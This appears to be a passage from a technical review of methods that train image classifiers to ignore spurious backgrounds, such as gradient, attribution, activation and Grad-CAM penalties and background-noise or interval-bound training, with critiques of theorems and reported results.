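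Heo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a three-layer network and points on a plane. The horizontal position determines the class and the network should ignore the vertical position, so the ideal boundary is vertical. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary is nearly vertical beside each training point but curves elsewhere, so the predicted class of a new point can depend on its vertical position. Strong weight decay straightens the boundary. Training on whole ranges of vertical positions gives nearly straight boundaries without weight decay.

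Their Theorem 1 is an attempt to make the argument general. It replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. A length scale determines how far this similarity extends, and a long one produces smooth functions. Heo and colleagues condition the process on the training labels and on a nuisance gradient of exactly zero at every training point, as if the penalty had worked perfectly. They then derive a lower bound on how much the fitted function changes when the nuisance feature increases by $\delta$:

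$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big).$$

Here $\alpha/\beta$ is the expected value of one over the squared length scale, and $\Theta(\cdot)$ means "of the order of". According to the bound, keeping the change small requires a small $\alpha/\beta$, which allows only very smooth functions. The object feature has the same prior, so it is smoothed as well. A separate length scale for the nuisance would solve this, but Heo and colleagues argue that a deep network has no equivalent setting for each feature, only general controls such as weight decay.

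The theorem is better read as an illustration than as a firm bound. Its proof assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to every training point. The proof also multiplies inequalities by fitted coefficients that may be negative, which would reverse the inequalities. In addition, the fitted function stays within a fixed range, so its changes cannot keep exceeding a quantity that grows with $x_2^6$.

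Heo and colleagues give a separate result for two-layer ReLU networks. They state that if the background gradient is zero at a training image, moving the background by $\Delta x$ changes the output by an amount of the order of $\|\Delta x\|$ times the sum of the squared weights. But the last step of their proof gives only an upper bound. Small weights therefore keep the change small, but large weights need not make it large, because a network whose background weights are all zero does not respond to the background however large its other weights are. So it does not follow that gradient penalties *need* strong smoothing for networks in general. A network can still get a perfect penalty score while relying completely on the background, as the small network above shows.

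In the plant test of Heo and colleagues, the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 54.8% to 68.2% on backgrounds of average colour. With three increasing strengths of background noise, the penalised network scored 66.1%, 53.4% and 34.8%. It beat ERM every time, but its accuracy fell steeply as the noise grew. The fall is consistent with a penalty that reduces sensitivity mainly near the training images, although noise that strong could confuse a network for other reasons.

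The evidence on weight decay is less clear. Heo and colleagues tuned it together with $\lambda$ and reached 72.5% on Decoy MNIST. In a separate test of six values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 1,000, five gave between 39% and 50%. The sixth gave 64.1%, but they list the same result and spread for a method based on group labels, so it may be a copying error. They do not state the weight decay for this test, so the lower results suggest but do not prove that smoothing was important.

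Perturbing the background during training, or penalising the largest gradient in a region around each image, addresses the problem more directly because both methods evaluate the network on inputs other than the training images.

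## Penalising activation maps, attention and other attributions

An attribution penalty can use input gradients or any other score of how much each image location contributed to the network's output, as long as the score is differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. Researchers have tried other scores because input gradients are slow to penalise and describe only the effects of small changes to each image. Some nuisances also have no region that a mask could mark.

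### Influence functions

One option is to keep the input gradient but multiply it by a second quantity. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example changed slightly. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, penalise the product of a simplified influence function and the input gradient. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on image $i$ and $g_{id}$ for the input gradient of Ross and colleagues at pixel $d$, their penalty is

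$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_d\Big(m_{id}\Big[\sum_j\frac{\partial^2\ell_i}{\partial x_{id}\,\partial\theta_j}\Big]g_{id}\Big)^2.$$

The term in square brackets measures how much changing the pixel would alter the next parameter update. A full influence function also accounts for the curvature of the loss, but Shao and colleagues leave the curvature out.

In the two-pixel model with squared error and a perfect fit, the bracket equals $4w_2y$ and the penalty is $16w_2^4$. This penalty strongly discourages heavy reliance on the background but has hardly any effect on slight reliance. At a background weight of 0.5 it is 1, compared with 0.25 under the penalty $w_2^2$, and at a weight of 0.1 it is 0.0016, compared with 0.01.

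The masks may also contain −1, which is meant to mark pixels that the network should use. But the printed loss squares the mask value, so −1 has the same effect as 1.

Shao and colleagues trained VGG-16, a large convolutional network, to distinguish horses from dogs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of photographs. Some pictures carry a source tag in the corner, which the network had learned to use. When the researchers randomised the marked region, making the tag useless, ERM scored 71%, the input-gradient penalty 81% and the influence penalty 84%. When they randomised everything else instead, the scores were 74%, 65% and 76% respectively. The network trained with the influence penalty could still classify from the marked region alone, slightly better than the ERM network, so it had not stopped using the tag.

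The result on plant leaves is more convincing. With the background randomised, accuracy was 50% for ERM, 54% for the gradient penalty and 62% for the influence penalty. With the leaf randomised, the accuracies were 70%, 54% and 51% respectively, so the network trained with the influence penalty could learn almost nothing from the background.

### Contributions to the output

Contextual decomposition measures how much a region of the image contributes to the output, rather than how the output would respond to a small change in that region. Laura Rieger and colleagues built the CDEP penalty on it in 2020. The decomposition splits every value inside the network into a part $\beta$ from the chosen region and a part $\gamma$ from the rest of the image. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns these into $W\beta$ and $W\gamma$, and the method divides the layer's bias between them in proportion to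 their sizes. A ReLU unit turns them into $\mathrm{relu}(\beta)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(\beta+\gamma)-\mathrm{relu}(\beta)$, which add up to the unit's output. At the last layer, $\beta$ is the region's contribution to the score, and CDEP penalises the size of this contribution for the masked region.

CDEP's decomposition can reveal background reliance that a gradient misses. In the step-shaped network $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2+\frac12)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2-\frac12)-1$, the gradient at $x_2=1$ is zero, but the background parts of the two hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, and the background contributes the whole output of 1. The practical advantage is uncertain because CDEP's results on ISIC conflict.

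Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the output. It splits the score for a class among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. In the two-pixel model with weights 0.2 and 0.4 and a background signal of $2y$, the pixels receive $0.2y$ and $0.8y$. The gradient does not reflect that the background signal is twice as strong. ISNet, a method by Pedro Bassi and colleagues, penalises LRP relevance outside the object. The total relevance stays roughly equal to the score, so relevance removed from the background has to move to the object unless the score shrinks.

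### Penalising activations

A cheaper approach penalises the activations themselves, which are the outputs of units inside the network. In a convolutional network, each layer produces a stack of grids whose positions roughly match positions in the image. The targeted activation penalty (TAP) of Zhang and colleagues sums the activations of a layer over its stack to get a single grid $A^l$. With $m^l$ for the mask shrunk to the size of that grid, and $n$ for the number of layers penalised, the objective is

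$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{1}{n}\sum_l\big\|m_i^l\odot A^l(x_i)\big\|_1.$$

An ordinary forward pass already computes these activations, so TAP needs no second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues measured 11.8 training steps per second with TAP on VGG-16, compared with 12.1 without a penalty, 2.6 with the input-gradient penalty and 1.7 with the influence penalty. TAP used the same amount of memory as ordinary training (4.4 GB), while the input-gradient penalty used 9.7 GB.

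TAP also penalises the step-shaped network. Its hidden activations sum to 2 when $x_2=1$ and to 0 when $x_2=-1$, so the average penalty is 1. However, because this is a ReLU network, dividing the hidden activations by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 reduces the penalty to 0.1 without changing the predictions. Weight decay limits this rescaling because it penalises the larger output weights.

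Zhang and colleagues also prove that switching off all of a layer's units whose receptive fields contain a given pixel sets the layer's gradient with respect to that pixel to zero. Receptive fields grow with depth, so in deep layers this would mean switching off units far from the tag. In practice they widen the mask by only one pixel, so the guarantee does not apply to their method.

Their main experiments used the same tagged chest and knee X-rays as their teacher experiments, but with exact masks. The table shows performance after they swapped or shuffled the tags at test time. They report the F-score for pneumonia (higher is better) and the average error in grades for knee osteoarthritis (lower is better).

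| Training | Pneumonia: DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Knee: DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on images without tags | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.490 |
| ERM on tagged images | 0.426 | 0.711 | 0.717 | 1.650 | 1.641 | 1.587 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.429 | 0.891 | 0.928 | 1.233 | 1.224 | 1.167 |
| Influence penalty | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.825 | 1.322 | 1.304 | 1.422 |
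| TAP | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.587 |

TAP came close to training on images without tags in five of the six cases, and was somewhat worse for VGG-16 on knees. The other penalties were much less reliable. The gradient penalty for DenseNet-121 on pneumonia had a strength of only $10^{-7}$, so its result unsurprisingly matches ERM and the comparison is uninformative. TAP was less successful for DenseNet-121 on knees when the artefact was a stripe instead of a tag. Its error rose from 0.530 to 0.845 when the stripes no longer matched the grades.

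The activations help explain why the gradient penalty failed on knees. In VGG-16, only 2% of the tag area was among the strongest quarter of input gradients, but all of it was among the strongest quarter of activations in the last layer measured. Shuffling the tags raised the error from 0.275 to 1.167, so the network still relied on them.

A strong activation does not prove reliance either. In the VGG-16 trained on pneumonia images without tags, about 97% of the tag area was among the strongest activations in three of the four layers measured, yet swapping the tags barely affected the model's F-score. Later layers need not use what earlier ones detect, so TAP also penalises some harmless activations.

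### Nuisances that no region contains

A mask is no help if the nuisance is the brightness of the whole image or lies on top of the object. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, replace the mask with a direction in the network's activations. The developer labels each image $t=1$ if it contains the nuisance and $t=0$ if not. With $a(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, and bars for averages, the direction and the penalty are

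$$h=\sum_x\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)(t-\bar t),\qquad \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f\cdot h\big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when a small step along $h$ leaves the output unchanged. Training has to freeze every layer up to the chosen one, because changing those layers would make $h$ outdated. Like the input-gradient penalty, this one measures the effect of small changes only.

The direction that best separates images with the nuisance from those without it can be the wrong choice for $h$, because it can differ from the nuisance's effect on the activations. Suppose the nuisance adds 1 to the first of two activations, and both contain the same random noise $n$, so $a=(t+n,\,n)$. The best separating direction is $(1,-1)$, since subtracting the second activation from the first removes the noise. If a network outputs the sum of the two activations, its gradient is $(1,1)$, so its penalty along $(1,-1)$ is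 zero even though the nuisance changes its output by 1. The formula for $h$ gives $(1,0)$, the actual effect of the nuisance. In tests on VGG-16, directions from this formula had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average effect, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from standard classifiers.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the penalty by brightening the hand X-rays of one class in a bone-age dataset, fine-tuning VGG-16, and then brightening every test image. Accuracy on the brightened test images was 49.8% with ordinary training and 77.7% with the latent penalty. On unaltered images, accuracy was 78.8% with either method. An input-gradient penalty with a mask over the whole image made no difference. On skin photographs with a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels, the latent penalty raised accuracy from 34.9% to 57.0%, and the gradient penalty raised it to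 42.8%.

The penalty can also lower accuracy on clean images. With EfficientNet-B0 on the same skin photographs, it raised accuracy on images with the hidden message from 62.9% to 75.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 78.7%. The penalised direction may overlap with useful features, which the penalty then suppresses too. Restricting the penalty to one class can avoid some of this harm. Dreyer and colleagues removed the effect of a timestamp on ImageNet's class for "tench", a fish, without losing accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", for which similar features are legitimate evidence.

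### How an empty map can satisfy the penalty

Many methods use Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's activation grids into one map for a class. For a class score $s$, grids $A^k$ and $n$ positions per grid, the map is

$$G=\mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac1n\sum_p\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_p}.$$

Papers often call such a map the network's "attention", although it differs from the attention layers in a transformer. The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class, so the map can be empty even when the network relies entirely on the background.

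A penalty on background attention can be zero even when a network classifies using only the background. For example, a network might have a grass detector and a sand detector, and score "cow" as minus the amount of sand and "camel" as minus the amount of grass. A cow on grass then gets scores of 0 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", so the network correctly answers "cow" without using the animal. The Grad-CAM map for "cow" is empty, because the "cow" score does not depend on grass and the picture contains no sand.

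One remedy is to reward attention on the object as well. CAMAL, the method of Hundal and colleagues, compares the average attention inside and outside the core region. With the core mask $c=1-m$ and a map $a$ with values between 0 and 1, these averages are

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_p c_pa_p}{\sum_p c_p},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum_p(1-c_p)a_p}{\sum_p(1-c_p)},$$

and the training objective adds $\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$, averaged over the images. On a 2 × 2 map with the object in the top row, suppose that

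$$c=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $\alpha=(0.8+0.2)/2=0.5$ and $\beta=(0.6+0)/2=0.3$, so the CAMAL term is −0.2. Raising either top value by 0.1, or lowering the bottom-left value by 0.1, lowers the term by 0.05. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the map equals the core mask. An empty map scores 0, so it is no longer optimal.

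Other losses treat the core differently. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues) compares four of them, including the Energy loss it proposes, which maximises the share of positive attribution inside the core. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a logarithmic loss with separate terms for the core and the background. The table shows all of these losses applied to the 2 × 2 example and four simpler maps. In the formulas, $\hat a$ is the map divided by its largest value.

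| Loss | Formula | Example map | Empty | One core cell | Whole core | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | $\beta$ | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CAMAL | $\beta-\alpha$ | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rescaled background penalty | $\sum(1-c)\hat a^2$ | 0.56 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Energy | $-\sum ca/\sum a$ | −0.63 | undefined | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| L1 distance | $\frac14\sum\lvert c-\hat a\rvert$ | 0.38 | undefined | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
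| Per-pixel cross-entropy | $-\frac12\sum c\log\hat a$ | 0.69 | undefined | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Concept-guided | $-\frac{0.5}{2}\sum c\log a-\frac{1.2}{2}\sum(1-c)\log(1-a)$ | 1.01 | infinite | infinite | 0 | infinite |

The background-only loss gives the same perfect score to an empty map and to one that covers the object. Dividing by the largest value, or by the total as the Energy loss does, prevents a network from lowering the loss by scaling down the whole map. The Energy loss can be low when attention falls on any part of the core, while CAMAL, the L1 distance and the logarithmic losses are lower when attention fills all of it. Per-pixel cross-entropy ignores the background, so a map that is bright everywhere gets a perfect score.

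Hundal and colleagues tested the background-only loss by distorting true masks to simulate attention maps. When they shrank the map inside the object, the loss did not change. When they shifted the map, the average rank correlation between the size of the shift and the loss was 0.50, compared with at least 0.97 for CAMAL. Because the maps were simulated, the test does not show which loss produces the better classifier.

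Rewarding the core does not fully remove the problem in the grass-and-sand example either. If the network adds 0.01 times the output of a cow detector to the "cow" score, the map for a cow on grass highlights only the cow and looks perfect once rescaled. The network would still classify a cow on sand as a camel.

### Bounding boxes and the choice of layer

Rao and colleagues tested the four losses on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two sets of everyday photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They fine-tuned pretrained networks using bounding boxes, which take less work to draw than exact outlines but include some background. To save time, they computed the attribution for only one randomly chosen correct class per image.

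They measured the share of positive attribution inside the boxes and the overlap between the boxes and the highlighted area. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between the first measure and classification performance, and the L1 distance gave the best overlap. This is partly because the Energy loss directly optimises the share of attribution inside the boxes, while the L1 distance trains the map to fill them.

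The Energy loss suits bounding boxes because a network can satisfy it by focusing on the object and ignoring the background in the box's corners. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results hardly changed with the Energy loss but got clearly worse with the L1 distance. Training with boxes for 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points and lowered the F1 score by 0.3 points.

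For pixel-level attributions, the type of network mattered a lot. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached a share of 55.8% with an F1 score of 69.0%. A B-cos ResNet-50, whose design makes each output an exact sum of pixel contributions, reached 71.7% with an F1 score of 79.4%. For attributions at the last layer, the penalty worked well for all the networks.

Penalising a deeper layer also made training faster, because the attribution does not have to pass through the whole network. For B-cos networks, training was 1.7 times as fast with a middle layer as with pixels, and 2.1 times as fast with the last layer. The pixel attributions often improved almost as much as when training penalised them directly.

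Better maps are only indirect evidence that a network relies less on the background, so Rao and colleagues also used a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird during training. With bounding boxes for 1% of the training images, the Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%, and the L1 distance to 51.1%. A few annotations were therefore enough to change the network's predictions, but it still misclassified almost half of the waterbirds on land.

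### Rewarding the core in trained networks

Hundal and colleagues trained six architectures with CAMAL on photographs of pets and flowers and on breast ultrasound images. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of architecture and dataset. The largest loss was for a vision transformer on pets, where accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. (A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention layers to combine them.) Removing the pixels that the map marked as important also reduced confidence faster in networks trained with CAMAL than in those trained ordinarily.

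However, better-aligned attention does not seem to explain the gains in accuracy. The attention of networks guided by rough CLIP regions overlapped far less with the true masks than CAMAL's did, but CAMAL was more accurate in only half of the combinations. The test images also came from the same datasets as the training images, so these results do not show whether CAMAL helps when backgrounds change.

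Elisha and colleagues test the core reward more directly. They fine-tuned large pretrained networks, mostly vision transformers, on 1,500 images, using a form of LRP adapted to transformers. Their masks mark parts such as a bird's beak and wings. They used a language model to propose the parts for each class and a segmentation model to locate them in the images.

Training only to align the maps could make the classifier less accurate, so Elisha and colleagues added a term that reinforces the network's own predicted class. They report that accuracy drops severely without such a term, but in their ablation, which removes one term at a time, the effect on ordinary images is more moderate. The table gives accuracy for one vision transformer, ViT-B. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers mislabel, and ObjectNet varies backgrounds, viewpoints and the positions of objects.

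| Training | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| All terms | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% |
| Without the classification term | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% |
| Without background suppression | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% |
| Without the core reward | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% |

Removing the core reward hardly affected accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but lowered it by 1.3 points on ordinary images. Removing background suppression lowered accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet-A, but hardly affected it on ordinary images. So in this experiment, background suppression produced most of the robustness, while the core reward mainly protected accuracy on ordinary images. The classification term may also have prevented the empty maps that a background penalty alone allows.

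These differences are somewhat uncertain, because Elisha and colleagues report that the full method with ViT-B reaches 24.1% on ImageNet-A in this ablation, but 26.1% and 27.8% in other comparisons. Their claim that masks of parts work better than masks of whole objects is uncertain for the same reason, since it rests on a difference of 1.9 points on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ImageNet-A also rose for classes that they left out of fine-tuning, by an average of 8.0 points across four networks, compared with 7.3 points for the classes they included. But neither ImageNet-A nor ObjectNet changes only the background, so some of the improvement may not come from relying less on it.

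### Resolution and cost

The table compares the attributions by the detail they provide and the training time they add. Times are relative to training without a penalty unless stated otherwise.

| Attribution | Resolution | Training cost | Architectures tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, as timed by Zhang and colleagues | Pixels | 3.1 to 4.7 times as long | VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 |
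| Influence times input gradient, as timed by Zhang and colleagues | Pixels | 5.3 to 7.1 times as long; out of memory on DenseNet-121 | VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | One score per region | Extra forward computation | Pretrained and small convolutional networks |
| Activations (TAP) | Grid of each chosen layer | Within about 5% of ordinary training | VGG-16, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-v2 |
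| Latent gradient, Dreyer and colleagues | No location | About 20% longer on VGG-16 | VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 |
| B-cos contributions, Rao and colleagues | Pixels or a layer's grid | Last layer 2.1 times as fast as pixels | B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-S |
| Grad-CAM in CAMAL, Hundal and colleagues | Grid of a late layer | 0.2% to 73% longer | ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T, EfficientNet-B0, ViT-B/16, SwinV2-T, MaxViT-T |
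| LRP, Elisha and colleagues | Patches in transformers | Extra backward relevance pass | ViT-B, DINOv2, DeiT-III, ConvNeXt-V2 |

Increases in training time are only roughly comparable across papers. For the input-gradient penalty on VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues measured 4.7 times the ordinary training time, while Dreyer and colleagues measured 1.73 times.

To save computation, CAMAL adds up the class scores of all images in a minibatch and runs one backward pass from the total. This gives each image the same map as a separate pass would, provided that no layer after the one supplying the map mixes information between images. Batch normalisation in a later layer would break this condition, because it rescales activations using statistics from the whole minibatch.

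Using a late layer saves computation but loses spatial detail. In a standard ResNet, the last activation map has 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square and is computed from an even wider area. This is precise enough to separate a lesion from a calibration patch on the other side of the image, but too coarse to separate a duck from the water touching it.

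## Training on perturbed backgrounds

A gradient penalty measures a network's sensitivity to background pixels only at the training images, and a network can have small gradients there but still depend on the background. A developer can instead alter the background pixels of training images and train the network to predict the correct label for the altered images. This tests the network on other inputs and doesn't require attribution.

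### Core risk minimisation

The core risk minimisation (CoRM) of Singla and colleagues minimises the expected loss under Gaussian noise on the background:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+m\odot z),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The formula reduces to ERM when every pixel is core. The noise strength $\sigma$ controls how much of the background remains visible. Gaussian noise is a convenient choice, but the formula also works with other distributions or with adversarial changes.

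Nobody can compute the inner expectation exactly, because it averages over every possible noise image. Singla and colleagues approximate it with a single sample. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Decide at random whether this minibatch gets noise, for example with probability 0.5.
2. If it does, draw one noise image per photograph, multiply it by the mask and add it to the photograph.
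3. Compute the cross-entropy loss and update the network.

Using one noise sample makes individual updates less precise but does not bias them, because every step draws new noise. Withholding the noise with probability 0.5 changes the objective to the average of the ERM and CoRM losses. The network therefore also has to do well on clean photographs, which counters the overfitting to noise described earlier.

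They also tested an input-gradient penalty, which they call saliency regularisation:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sal}} = \big\|m\odot\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big\|^2.$$

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, which almost vanishes on images that the network classifies with high confidence, so it has little effect on them. Adding noise to the image before the forward pass may reduce this weakness, because the penalty, computed after the backward pass, then applies to the gradient at the noisy image, where the network is probably less confident.

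### Results on Salient ImageNet-1M

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 15 epochs on 224 × 224 pixel centre crops. They used no data augmentation because they wanted to show that the approach was feasible rather than reach the highest accuracy. The table gives averages and spreads over four trials.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
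| ERM | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Background noise | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the 11.84-point gain in core accuracy from using both methods is almost seven times its standard error. The gains from noise alone (7.21 points) and saliency regularisation alone (2.35 points) are only about twice theirs. The 0.58-point rise in clean accuracy with both methods could be chance. The safest reading is that the combination improved core accuracy without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy.

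Part of the gain in core accuracy may come from training on noise that resembles the test noise. This objection does not apply to saliency regularisation alone, which used no noise in training, but its effect was small.

### Why small noise acts like a gradient penalty

Suppose the noise is small enough to approximate the loss around each image by a quadratic. The linear term averages to zero because the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. Noise in different pixels is independent, so only the second derivative for each pixel remains:

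$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(x+m\odot z)\big]\approx \ell(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_d m_d^2\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial x_d^2}.$$

For squared error, $\ell=(f-y)^2$, half the second derivative is

$$\frac12\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial x_d^2}=\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2+(f-y)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_d^2}.$$

When the network fits the training label, $f-y$ is zero and the last term disappears. The noise then adds $\sigma^2\|m\odot\nabla_x f\|^2$ to the loss, which is an input-gradient penalty with $\lambda=\sigma^2$.

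*Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) credits the general result to Bishop (1995). *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) shows that noise confined to certain directions penalises only the part of the gradient in those directions. A background mask is a simple case because it confines the noise to the background pixels.

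Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, for which Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the corresponding penalty. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the true class and $s$ the difference between the two logits. For masked noise, their formula becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\sum_d m_d^2\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2.$$

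For the same dependence on the background, the penalty from small noise is about 25 times weaker at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$, whereas saliency regularisation is 2,500 times weaker. The noise penalty therefore keeps much more of its strength on images that the network already classifies confidently.

Camuto and colleagues checked the approximation by training some networks with noise and others with the explicit penalty. On photographs of house numbers, the two kinds of network had similar test losses throughout training. They added noise to the whole image and to the hidden layers, so the experiment supports the general approximation but not its use with masks.

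The equivalence also lets a developer estimate how much noise to add. In the earlier two-feature example, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ corresponds to $\lambda=0.0625$, which lowers the background weight only from 0.67 to 0.62. Lowering it to 0.2 takes $\lambda=1.75$, or $\sigma\approx1.32$, which is larger than the background signal.

Large noise can also reveal reliance that a gradient misses. The step-shaped network described earlier predicts the label from a background pixel $x_2=\pm1$ and has zero gradient at both values. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ raises its expected squared error by only 0.001, because it rarely moves the pixel onto the slope between the two flat parts. With $\sigma=1$, the expected squared error is 0.51, and the network gives the wrong label 16% of the time.

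### Average, worst-case and interval losses

Heo and colleagues keep the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and add a loss for the worst background perturbation up to a given size:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\rho\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+m_i\odot\epsilon),y_i\big)\Big\}.$$

The limit $\kappa$ is the most any background pixel may change, and $\rho$ is the weight of the second loss. The true maximum is usually too hard to compute for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues test three substitutes.

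The average version (Avg-Ex) replaces the maximum with the mean loss over several copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise added to the background. With $\rho=1$, it has the same objective as CoRM with noise on half the minibatches, apart from a factor of two.

The worst-case version (PGD-Ex) searches for a harmful perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for attacking classifiers:

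1. Start with a perturbation of the background.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the background pixels.
3. Move each of these pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has changed by more than $\kappa$, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, seven times in total, then train on the original and the perturbed image together.

For small $\kappa$, the largest increase in the loss is about $\kappa\|m\odot\nabla_x\ell\|_1$, which is $\kappa$ times the sum of the absolute background gradients. For larger $\kappa$, the search may stop at a local maximum, so it can underestimate the largest increase.

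The interval version (IBP-Ex) overestimates the damage instead. It uses interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every unit in the network:

1. Give each background pixel the range from $x-\kappa$ to $x+\kappa$ and each core pixel its exact value.
2. Pass the ranges through each linear layer. If a range has centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$, the new centre is $W\mu+b$ and the new half-width is $|W|r$.
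3. Apply each ReLU to both ends of its range.
4. At the output, take the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class.
5. Compute the cross-entropy of these logits and add it to the ordinary loss with weight $\rho$.

If the network still gives the right class in step 4, no permitted change to the background can alter the prediction. Heo and colleagues raise $\kappa$ gradually from zero during training and lower $\rho$ from 1 to 0.5.

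The bounds are loose because they are computed as if each unit in a layer could take its worst value independently. This looseness can be useful. For the step-shaped network at $x_2=1$ with $\kappa=0.4$, the output is 1 for every permitted background, so even a perfect worst-case search finds nothing to penalise. The two hidden units range from 1.1 to 1.9 and from 0.1 to 0.9, so step 2 gives an output range of −0.6 to 2.6. This range includes wrong predictions, so the interval loss penalises the network even though its true output does not change.

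The interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and Heo and colleagues recommend the interval version only for small networks. On the skin-lesion data, training took 2.2 times as long as ERM with intervals and 4.9 times as long with the PGD search. Adding a gradient penalty raised these figures to 3.5 and 7.0.

### The guarantee and its limits

Heo and colleagues argue that training on perturbations does not need the strong smoothing that their Theorem 1 associates with gradient penalties. Theorem 2 uses the same Gaussian-process model, with one core feature $x_1$ and one background feature $x_2$. An input counts as covered if its loss is below a small threshold $\phi$. The quantity $C$ is the largest distance, measured along $x_2$, from any possible input to the nearest covered one. The theorem states that

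$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\ \le\ 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

where $\alpha/\beta$ is again the expected inverse squared length scale, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in the background and $f_{\max}$ the largest output. A gradient penalty can lower this kind of bound only by making $\alpha/\beta$ small, which smooths the core feature too. Training that covers nearly all backgrounds makes $C$ small, so the function can remain flexible.

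The argument is sensible, but the stated bound is too strong. If every input is covered, $C$ is zero and the theorem implies that the background has no effect. But with squared error and $\phi=0.01$, two covered inputs with the same label can still differ in output by up to 0.2. The definition of $C$ also does not include the core feature, so the nearest covered input might show a different object.

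More importantly, the theorem gives no method for making $C$ small. In the step-shaped example with $\kappa=0.4$, the network has zero loss on every perturbed training image but misclassifies every image whose background is reversed. For a positive object on a background of $x_2=-1$, the nearest background with low loss is about 1.5 away. The perturbation loss becomes positive once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.5, because the worst perturbation then reaches the slope. A network with a steeper step could keep the loss at zero until $\kappa$ exceeds 1, when the perturbed backgrounds of the two classes overlap.

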